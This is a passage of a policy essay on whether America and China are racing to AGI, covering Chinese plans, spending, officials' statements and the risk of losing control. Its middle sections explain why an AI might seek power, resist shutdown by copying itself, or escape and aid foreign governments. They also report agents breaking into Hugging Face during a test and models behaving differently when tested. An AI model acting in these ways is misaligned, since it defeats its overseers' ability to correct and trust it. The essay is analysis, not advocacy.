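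Roosevelt's decision was still reasonable, because a German bomb was possible and waiting for certainty could have meant waiting until Germany had one. Continuing the project was harder to defend once the original reason for it had gone, yet hardly anyone thought to stop. Americans who want to race China because it might be racing too can cite Roosevelt's decision, but they should say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

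### Threats that Americans underestimated

Americans have also often underestimated threats, sometimes from the same country and the same weapons they overestimated at other times, so a list of false alarms alone can wrongly suggest that every warning is false.

On 20 September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, helped to expose the missile gap as false in 1961, but later underestimated the same opponent. In 1965 he said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's, and around 1970 it overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles. His error is especially relevant here because it concerned what a rival wanted. The Soviet Union was behind and seemed to have accepted it, much as some people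 now say of China.

The worst underestimate was of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. It then expanded its secret programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

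The Soviet government hid its biological weapons programme for almost two decades. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. The size of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

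Public statements would have badly misled anyone judging Soviet intentions on biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues allow for this kind of secrecy when they write that China is not obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence "at any rate in public". A large AGI project would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. But satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether it is running a shopping app or training a model for the army.

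The Soviet case also involves some threat inflation. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command at Biopreparat before he moved to America in 1992, said he had believed that the Americans were secretly running a similar programme. They weren't, but the belief helped to sustain the Soviet programme.

### What the origin of a story can prove

The obvious reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that an interested party can be right. Scale AI's advertisement warning of China's rapid progress would have helped the company whether or not the warning was true. But it appeared the day after DeepSeek released R1, which convinced many people outside the industry that Chinese laboratories were close behind. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, quotes Stanford researchers as finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". By their measure, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percent ahead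 of its Chinese counterpart. Models with similar test scores can still differ greatly in what they can do, but the warnings about Chinese progress had some basis in fact.

The companies' motives should change how much weight their warnings get. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is making a determined attempt to build AGI, and then hears an American AI company say that it is. If the company would have said so whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 30%. Many critics of the race story show that the speaker had a reason to make the claim, and then mistakenly treat the claim as false.

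The test scores are evidence of Chinese companies' abilities, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's main claim is about China's aims. Knowing who wrote the American version of the story does little to settle that claim, because China could have such a plan even if a Washington lobbyist had made the story up. Amadori and colleagues, who report his argument with some sympathy, also mention that the Bank of China has announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics, and that Beijing has reportedly warned leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States. A government might do both because it wants AGI, or because it wants to improve its factories and reduce leaks.

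Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right that the story of an AI race with China came mostly from Americans, many of whom profited from it. That is a good reason to stop treating the story as common knowledge, but only evidence from China can settle whether he is also right that China is not racing.

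## The case that no government would stay in control

A third group of writers thinks the Chinese government's aims matter less than Washington supposes, because a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably not obey the government that paid for it. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, writes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that if America and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines".

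### Why an AI might seek power

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI to prove mathematical theorems and gives it no interest in politics. It could prove more theorems with more computers, and it would prove none if somebody switched it off or retrained it to write advertisements. A system clever enough to work this out has a reason to acquire computers and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal. Almost any other long-term goal would give it the same reasons. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

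The system could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. The system would not need to be conscious either. Tegmark points out that someone fleeing a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether it has goals in the human sense.

A system could acquire the wrong goal in several ways. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that roughly matches what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can also see what a system does during training but not why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training and then very different behaviour afterwards. Rendall and colleagues add that the most powerful systems will probably serve states that want more influence abroad, so some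 developers may deliberately train their systems to seek power.

The same reasoning applies wherever the developers live, so a Chinese AGI of this kind would take power from the Chinese Communist Party, and an American one would take it from the US government. Such an AGI might not even stay on its own country's side. Rendall and colleagues cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaping AI could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

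Pulling the plug, which people often suggest in reply, would work on a weak system, but a superintelligence would expect the attempt and could copy itself to other computers first, or persuade someone to leave it running.

The argument is uncertain. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has little reason to acquire a second data centre, and developers may learn to build systems that accept correction. Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat. In a survey of 2,778 AI experts the same year, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that some power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, counting systems too weak to take over anything.

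### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" because he thinks both countries would lose massively if either one finished, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects this because he believes engineers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also criticizes the leading companies for spending much less on control than on capability. Most of their safety work, he says, trains models not to *say* bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

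Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He thinks a company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, because even the loser of the race would be better off if the winner's AGI stayed under control, so any company with a plan would have reason to share it. But a company that thinks disaster unlikely might keep a partial method secret for commercial reasons. Still, it is fair to ask for a plan from companies that describe the danger as enormous.

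He wants governments to regulate AGI like aircraft or medicines. Regulators approve a jet engine only if its chance of failing is below 0.0001% per hour, and nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AGI. Until someone can, he would ban AGI and let companies develop "tool AI", meaning any AI that people can control. Several readers objected that this assumes the problem is already solved. One pointed out that a sufficiently good assistant could help somebody build the dangerous kind of AI.

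Tegmark expects China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as it did with other dangerous products. He told a reader who feared dictatorship more than extinction that it would still be "crazy" for anyone, including China, to build AGI without a convincing plan for keeping control. The Party should find this argument especially persuasive. It has spent decades making sure no army, church or company can challenge it, and an AGI it could not control would threaten it more than any of them.

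The danger of losing control of an AGI only restrains leaders who believe in it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a leadership that values control may also be too confident that it can keep it. Tegmark thought in 2024 that China's leaders were more worried about losing control than Western leaders were, though the same reader found his evidence weak.

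### Do the reasons for racing also make it dangerous?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who shares two beliefs held by advocates of racing should fear a race. The beliefs are that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other, and that governments are rational and know this. The paper takes no position on how likely humans are to lose control.

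If China knew that an American project would leave it defenceless, it might attack the project before it was finished. If America did finish, it would have a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies, including America's, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve so fast that rivals have no time to catch up or interfere. Engineers would then have very little time to learn whether the methods that controlled one system still worked on a far more capable successor.

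Even a perfectly obedient system could destroy American democracy. Whoever commanded it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to be fast and secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to set rules for it.

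Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing defeats its own purpose. But their premises do not strictly contradict the case for a race, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose the American government is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end either in Chinese domination or in nobody having control. A government that considers these disasters equally bad will accept a 10% risk of losing control to avoid the 20% risk. If its chance of losing control were 30%, it should hold back.

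The answer also depends on whether the disasters are equally bad. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. Someone with his values would refuse the 10% risk, since even a brutal dictatorship might eventually fall.

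Their argument makes it very hard for an advocate of racing to believe both that AI will improve so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive and that engineers will have plenty of time to test each new system. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this in *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that things "could easily go off the rails during a rapid intelligence explosion".

### What speed does to safety research

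Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, explain in more detail how hurrying makes control harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each developer has a *safety range*, the level of capability it knows how to handle safely, and a *capability frontier*, the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Tests help it see when the frontier is about to leave the range, but they are useful only if the developer can then stop.

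Much AI safety research consists of tests like these. Researchers check whether a model can help with dangerous tasks, deceives people, or has hidden objectives. A company gains little from these tests if it won't stop for a bad result. People who promise that safety research will make a race safe are therefore relying on research that is less useful during a race.

A race also leaves researchers less time. If it doubles the pace of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use those models as research assistants, before the next generation replaces them.

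Solving alignment would deal with only one of the five kinds of catastrophe on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list. In another, humans lose control even though every AI system follows its instructions. Companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until nobody could take those decisions back.

All this bears on the world-control claim, because a decisive strategic advantage is useful to Beijing only if Beijing still controls the system. A commenter under Tegmark's essay wrote the relationship as a formula, which in plain words is

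P(permanent dictatorship) = P(permanent dictatorship, if humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

Suppose two people agree that permanent dictatorship is 50% likely if humans keep control of AGI. One of them thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, so she puts dictatorship at 45% and loss of control at 10%. The other thinks the chance is only 20%, so he puts dictatorship at 10% and loss of control at 80%. She will worry mostly about who wins the race, and he will want to stop it. They disagree about whether humans would keep control, not about China, so evidence about Xi Jinping's intentions wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

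### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner accepts that a superintelligence might escape control, and he treats this as another reason to race. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argues that a country far ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by stopping to do more alignment work during an intelligence explosion.

Tegmark says that one camp in the AI safety community reasons similarly. Its members think that superintelligence is inevitable and that it would therefore be better for their own company or country to build it. If they are right that it is inevitable, it matters who builds it, because a skilled and cautious team with a year to spare is more likely to keep control than a careless team with no time.

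Supporters of a race can also argue that safety research depends on advanced AI. Lessons from today's models may not apply to much more capable ones, and those models could do some of the research themselves. Google DeepMind expects future AI to improve human oversight, and in 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human.

Whether a lead helps depends on how a country gets it. Suppose superintelligence is four years away at the present pace. An all-out American effort cuts that to two years and puts China a year behind. If America then uses the whole lead for safety work, it will have had three years to prepare, a year less than if it had never raced. Racing might still be worthwhile if researchers would learn more from a year with nearly superintelligent systems than from two years with today's. A lead gained by slowing China down would not shorten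 the time to prepare.

A government also has to be willing to use its lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. In early 2025 its cost-cutting programme targeted all federal employees still on probation, including most of the government's AI staff. Trump's November announcement of "joint guardrails" with Xi may mean that the administration is becoming more concerned. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait peacefully while America built up a lead and then stopped to do safety work.

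Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that AI companies are mostly racing each other. If this is right, even a willing government might find that its companies had no time to spare. A one-year national lead does little to help a laboratory whose American competitor is two weeks behind, unless Washington makes both of them stop.

OpenAI's record shows how easily a company can fail to provide the resources it promised. In 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, which included Aschenbrenner, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise.

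### Alignment might be easier than Tegmark thinks

Aschenbrenner calls the control of much smarter systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and some of Tegmark's readers agreed with him. One took up the challenge to publish a plan, which was to write or generate large sets of examples of human values and train the system on them before it could fool the people checking it. He accepted that the plan needed far more work, but thought only one of the many possible approaches had to succeed. Tegmark answered that the plan contained no proofs or numerical limits on the risk. The reader thought proofs were unnecessary and that several imperfect safeguards could cover one another's gaps.

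Tegmark's standard is probably too strict for judging whether a plan is promising, since engineers build many reliable things without mathematical proof that they will work. But engineers usually learn from early failures, and a single failure with a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. The reader's plan also depends on the system learning the right values before it can deceive anyone, which would be hard to check.

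Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the difficulty of alignment an open and "hotly-disputed" question. They think nobody can get decisive evidence until much more capable systems exist, and they expect most current methods to work only up to a certain level of capability. They advise against racing because it makes sense only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. This caution is sensible, but Aschenbrenner can also appeal to caution. He would say that holding back is wise only if Beijing does the same or turns out to be harmless.

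If alignment proves easy, most of the case that no government would stay in control fails. The world-control claim would become more plausible, because Beijing would have an obedient system too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover may make deliberate misuse of AI more likely.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, each published a technical report on it in August. Amodei has since admitted to milder incidents at Anthropic.

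Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, together with one from Britain's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. The Hugging Face attack, which happened at one of the world's leading laboratories, is good evidence for this. It also fits the power-seeking argument on a small scale, since the agents broke into another company's computers as a means to something else.

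The attack is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over. Earning a reward in a test is a narrow aim and doesn't require lasting power. The agents were also taking part in a hacking test, so it is less surprising that they broke into a computer than if an office assistant had done so. And an attack by one American company's agents can't show whether America or China would be more likely to lose control.

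The failure came early, did limited damage and gave engineers something to fix, which an optimist could find reassuring. But the engineers may not be able to tell whether they have fixed it. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently because of it, so good behaviour in next year's tests would be weaker evidence than it seems.

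OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. That is slight evidence against the view that a company in a race cannot stop, though a two-week pause gives up little even for a company with a lead of only a few months.

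## Is the Chinese state trying to build AGI?

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve factories, hospitals, schools and public services. Six months earlier, the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a think tank that follows Chinese politics, had published the opposite view, that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. If Chan is right, the first step of the world-control claim fails, at least for now.

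Both sides can find Chinese quotations to support them, because China's leaders, ministries, cities and companies want different things. Who is speaking matters a great deal, since Xi Jinping's statements set priorities for officials nationwide, while a company founder who promises AGI may be talking to investors.

### A word with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can describe a machine that matches humans at almost everything or just a chatbot that can write poems and code.

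In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, called for the development of *tongyong* AI, the first time the top leadership had used the term. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate about such evidence between two imaginary characters, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that everybody was talking about AGI a few months after ChatGPT's release, so the Politburo must at least have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that state media usually explain a big announcement afterwards, and that the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, explained this one. The newspaper contrasted specialised AI with AI that can do many tasks, and said that AI of the latter kind was still at an early stage.

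The Skeptic has the stronger argument here. The newspaper article shows what officials were supposed to understand, regardless of what individual leaders had in mind. The Believer has a stronger quotation from February 2025. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is harder to interpret as meaning a chatbot. But Gao runs a large state laboratory, which would benefit if the leadership agreed with him.

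American officials have made the English terms ambiguous too. After Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that it "respects the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Beijing can therefore agree to talks on "super intelligence" without having any view about superintelligence in the usual sense.

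### What the plans ask for

Americans who think China is racing often start with the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A country could reach that goal without AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that at the time Beijing was mostly interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. The AI "megaproject" that followed spread only about $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

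The State Council's more recent programme, AI Plus, dates from August 2025. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), AI devices, agents and applications are supposed to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It isn't obvious how anyone would measure this, but both targets are about how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models no more capable than today's.

The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 has a similar emphasis. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that it is the first plan since chatbots became popular and America restricted chip sales. Chinascope's *Xinhua* reports that the official news agency counted the word "intelligent" 16 times in the draft and connected it with industry, culture, public services and the management of society. Chan highlights the plan's interest in "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.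 China already has the factories and suppliers to build these in large numbers.

Some Chinese readers are unhappy with this approach. In October 2026 people shared a comparison online in which 55% of China's AI use, measured in the small chunks of text or video that models process, went on short dramas and other video, while 58% of America's went on programming, research and business automation. The figures may well be wrong, but the people sharing them complained that China had once again turned gunpowder into fireworks. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】人民日報：警惕「中國AI跑偏論」，中國AI前景光明* (2026), the *People's Daily* replied that China's advantage lay in putting AI into factories, fields and hospitals, and that the competition was a marathon. A government that privately expected AGI in two or three years would have little reason to have its main newspaper reassure people in this way.

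The government is also nervous about what AI will do to jobs. On 24 October 2026 the State Council told provinces to take a "steady and cautious" approach in industries that employ many people, and to assess the risk to jobs before approving projects that could cause large layoffs, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, finds AGI attractive because it could do work that people are now paid to do. He has argued that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry. Chen Deli of DeepSeek said in November 2025 that one might even measure the AI revolution's success by whether it replaced most jobs, though he also expected this to shake society to its foundations.

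In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor in Beijing who regularly talks to officials, compares the American search for superintelligence to a Daoist monk's search for immortality. He thinks China is wiser to build specialised systems that pay for themselves, but he may be praising a strategy that China has little choice but to follow. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, the scholar Huang Ping also describes China as good at adopting technology, but relatively weak at breakthroughs.

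The Jamestown Foundation's best argument is that Beijing doesn't have to choose between putting AI to use and pursuing AGI. Factories and hospitals that use AI pay the companies that develop the models, and those companies can spend the money on AGI. So a plan that never mentions AGI might still bring it closer. This is true, but it would be equally true if the government had never thought about AGI. The foundation's direct evidence about what the Party-state believes is weaker, since it relies partly on a statement by Wu, who speaks for Alibaba.

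### What officials say about the dangers

Chinese officials have discussed AI escaping human control, which suggests that at least some of them take very powerful AI seriously. Xi said at a national AI conference in July 2026, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control." He also criticised countries that stretch the concept of national security to cover AI, a reference to American export controls. The Wall Street Journal reported both remarks in an article that Mint republished.

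The country's internet regulator has been much more specific in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updates every year. In the 2025 edition it wrote that AI might one day make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, and pose a risk of "competing with humanity for control". In the 2026 edition, published in September, it added that AI was getting better at acting on people's behalf, at dealing with the physical world and at deception.

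ChinaTalk's Believer argues that nobody worries about such dangers without believing in transformative AI. That seems partly right, but regulators also list dangers they consider remote, and a government can believe AGI is possible without wanting to be the first to build it. Tegmark even expects the fear of losing control to hold China back.

In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. This sounds like the language of a race, though the first phrase is a stock one. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026), a survey of Chinese industry by a research team from the Party journal *Qiushi* and a state institute, had used almost the same words in April. In May the head of another state institute wrote in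 *Qiushi* that Xi considers AI a "strategic question" and has twice led Politburo study sessions on it (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, translated). China's leaders plainly think AI is extremely important, but they have said the same about chips, so these statements don't show that they expect AI to take over the world.

The details of Chen's article are about the Party's safety. He was most concerned that "hostile forces" would use fake videos, bots and machine-written rumours to turn the Chinese public against its government, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. He also worried that foreign spies would use AI to find secrets and weaknesses in software, and that the leading countries would monopolise technical standards. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that he didn't mention human extinction. In an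 earlier article, which Trivium China (2026) summarised in April, Chen had been struck by how much AI was used to choose targets and support commanders in the war between America, Israel and Iran. A minister with these worries will want China to have very good AI, but he has no particular need for AGI.

### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article warning that in a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates the term as "intelligence explosion", but notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean "intelligence burst". *Baofa* is also used for volcanic eruptions and epidemic outbreaks. On the looser reading, the article could be about AI suddenly getting much better by any means, not only by improving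 itself, but its warning about human survival is alarming either way.

Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. *Qiushi* prints speeches by Xi, but it also prints articles by engineers and institute directors who have a project to promote. Its editors are unlikely to have published something they thought would offend the leadership, so the idea is now respectable in the Party, but that doesn't mean Xi has accepted it.

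The Skeptic's method for the 2023 Politburo statement could also be used here. If the leadership means the warning in *Qiushi*, other official publications should start repeating it. Ten days after the *Qiushi* article, Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, wrote about AI on the front page of the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he complained of institutions lagging behind technology. But the dangers he listed were fake videos, biased algorithms and the manipulation of public opinion, and he wanted a national network that would use AI to spot threats early. His view is close to Chen's and far from *Qiushi*'s, though ten days is not much time for a new official position to spread.

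The article also did not call for slower development. Someone who accepted all of it could conclude either that China must reach an intelligence explosion before America does or that no one should reach one. The article is better evidence of what some people in the Party think AI might become than of what the state is trying to build.

### Ministries, cities and state institutes

Below the top leadership, parts of the Chinese state pay for work that they call AGI. After the Politburo's statement in 2023, the industry ministry included *tongyong* AI in a new funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain implants and the Metaverse. The projects were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. The city of Beijing and the provinces of Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI programmes, which included research on brain-inspired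 systems and on machines that understand cause and effect. Most of the applications they described were ordinary, such as health care and traffic management.

The Believer's case is stronger for the state's research institutes. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have argued for years that Americans overlook much of China's work on AGI because they focus mainly on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that in May 2021 a state institute for automation, the electronics company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". Peking University helped to set up a second organisation there in November 2022. The work in Wuhan includes testing embodied AI across the city before a planned national rollout. CSET considers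 this work potentially far more important than DeepSeek's.

Chinese officials use 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), or "autonomously controllable", for any technology that China can make and run without foreign help. This phrase can also mislead, because it sounds like a promise that humans will stay in control. An engineer used it in *Qiushi* in October to describe a computer network. The platform's first aim, to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce, was also fairly modest. Still, state institutes use the term AGI in the names of their projects, which makes it hard to maintain that the state has no interest in AGI.

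Zhu Songchun has asked for a national effort more openly than any other scientist. He left a professorship in Los Angeles in 2020 to run the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In March 2023, as a member of China's main political advisory body, he urged the government to treat AGI as it had once treated "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and missiles in the 1960s and put its first satellite into orbit in 1970. Zhu would not have needed to ask for such a programme if the government had already had one, yet people who think China is racing often quote him. Two years later, ChinaTalk noted that Xi still spoke about this kind of mobilisation only in general terms and had not applied it to AGI.

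The work of Zhu and the institutes in Wuhan shows a gap in Chan's testimony, which is mostly about language models, chips and robots. If AGI turned out to need a very different method, a cheap research programme might matter more than a large data centre. But nobody has shown that any of these alternatives works better than language models, and China's best-known AI companies have focused on language models, like those elsewhere.

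### The companies do want AGI

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Wu told investors in early 2025 that Alibaba's ultimate goal was AGI, by which he meant AI that can do more than 80% of what humans can. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

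Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has gone furthest in describing how it might reach AGI. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He called this the "Touch High Project" and promised to spend on safety too, including billions of dollars on understanding how AI systems reach their decisions. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November he described self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warned that it could make human oversight harder. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely.

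Not everyone in the industry agrees. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to build it. But opinion has shifted towards the enthusiasts. The investor Allen Zhu, who had called believers in AGI "delusional", said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a conference called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent among the speakers. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu seems to be an exception.

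How much this shows about the state depends on its relations with the companies. Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. ChinaTalk's Believer sees the meetings as state recognition. The Skeptic notes that hardware makers got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's annual report afterwards mentioned applications of large models and AI-enabled phones, but not AGI. An earlier premier praised Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, some years before regulators cracked down on his company. In 2023, regulators made Baidu wait months for a licence to offer its chatbot to the general public.

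Beijing's response to Claude Mythos Preview is better and more recent evidence for the Believer. The Wall Street Journal reports that the government was alarmed by the model's hacking ability and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu said in August that it had done so. In this case the state wanted a frontier AI capability rather than better consumer products. But it asked for that capability only after an American company had built it, and for ordinary reasons of national defence.

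The American government has no AGI project of its own either. Private companies are doing the work, with their own and their investors' money. China could in principle reach AGI the same way, and the Party has enough power over Chinese companies to take over a successful project later. So the first step of the claim could be true even if the state doesn't want AGI now, as long as somebody pays for it.

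### Money and chips

The American companies have far more to spend:

| Who is spending | On what | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | AI and cloud computing | $53 billion over three years | about $18 billion |
| Bank of China | the whole AI industry, including robotics | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Microsoft | AI infrastructure, 2025 | $80 billion | $80 billion |
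| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | capital spending planned for 2026 | $650 billion | $650 billion |

The last figure, from Chan's testimony in April, is out of date. After the companies reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. The table understates Chinese spending because it leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei. But the average company in the American group still plans to spend about ten times as much in a year as Alibaba.

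The Bank of China's funding looks most like a state drive to build AGI. When the bank announced it in January 2025, its chairman called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority. Officials from several major ministries attended the announcement. But the money also has to cover biological manufacturing, new materials and drones, and state banks are reluctant to fund risky research. ChinaTalk's Skeptic contrasts the funding with Stargate, an American project that aimed to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for AI alone.

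Chinese companies are short of chips as well as money, partly because of American export controls. Nvidia supplied at least 90% of China's AI chips before 2023, and Chinese makers had 41% of the market by 2025. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and the smaller Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Both companies' chips are considerably weaker than Nvidia's best, but 1.25 million of them would fill a dozen clusters of 100,000 if they all worked and went to a few customers.

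The Skeptic says that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them thinly over many small centres, some of which stood half idle. He concludes that China lacks belief in AGI more than it lacks chips. Chan thinks the laboratories are short of computing power. They could both be right, because a start-up can be desperate for chips while a provincial data centre has more than it needs. Only a government convinced that AGI was close would be likely to take chips from the data centre and give them to the start-up.

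### How far behind is China?

In April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told The Wall Street Journal much the same in September. Some of them found the American fear of catastrophe rather remote because they thought the technology was still at an early stage. One explanation, from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, is that people at American laboratories work with more advanced systems and so may see more dangerous behaviour.

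The gap can be small in particular areas. Alex Colville, an analyst at an Australian think tank, reported in November that a Moonshot model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important test of hacking ability, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous material on hacking. Anthropic published its safety report on Mythos 5 in June, so the gap on this test was about five months.

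Laboratories have incentives to misstate their own position. A Chinese company that says it is behind gives the US government less reason for new restrictions, while one with shares to sell, as Zhipu now has, would like to seem level with its American rivals. But Chan, who has neither incentive, gives about the same estimate as the laboratories, and Anthropic and ChinaTalk give similar estimates of six to nine months.

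China will probably not build AGI first if both countries continue as they are. It is behind, and America spends so much more on data centres that a sudden reversal is unlikely. A method that needs less computing power could still change this, and Chinese laboratories have had to become very good at getting results from fewer chips. Advocates of racing are more worried about what happens if America slows down. A one-year American pause would let China catch up with today's American models, but China would then have to do the remaining work itself, with less computing power and no newer American models to copy. Chan thinks copying explains only part of China's progress, so China would keep advancing, though more slowly than it does now.

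### What a state drive would look like

The one Chinese technology programme that resembles the Manhattan Project, a comparison Chan also makes, is for making chips. The third round of the national chip fund is worth $47 billion, and the new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around foreign restrictions. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, which no Western company may sell to China. If the leadership wanted AGI as badly as it wants chips, one would expect a similar programme, with a name, a powerful person in charge, scarce computing power concentrated in a few places, and growing secrecy.

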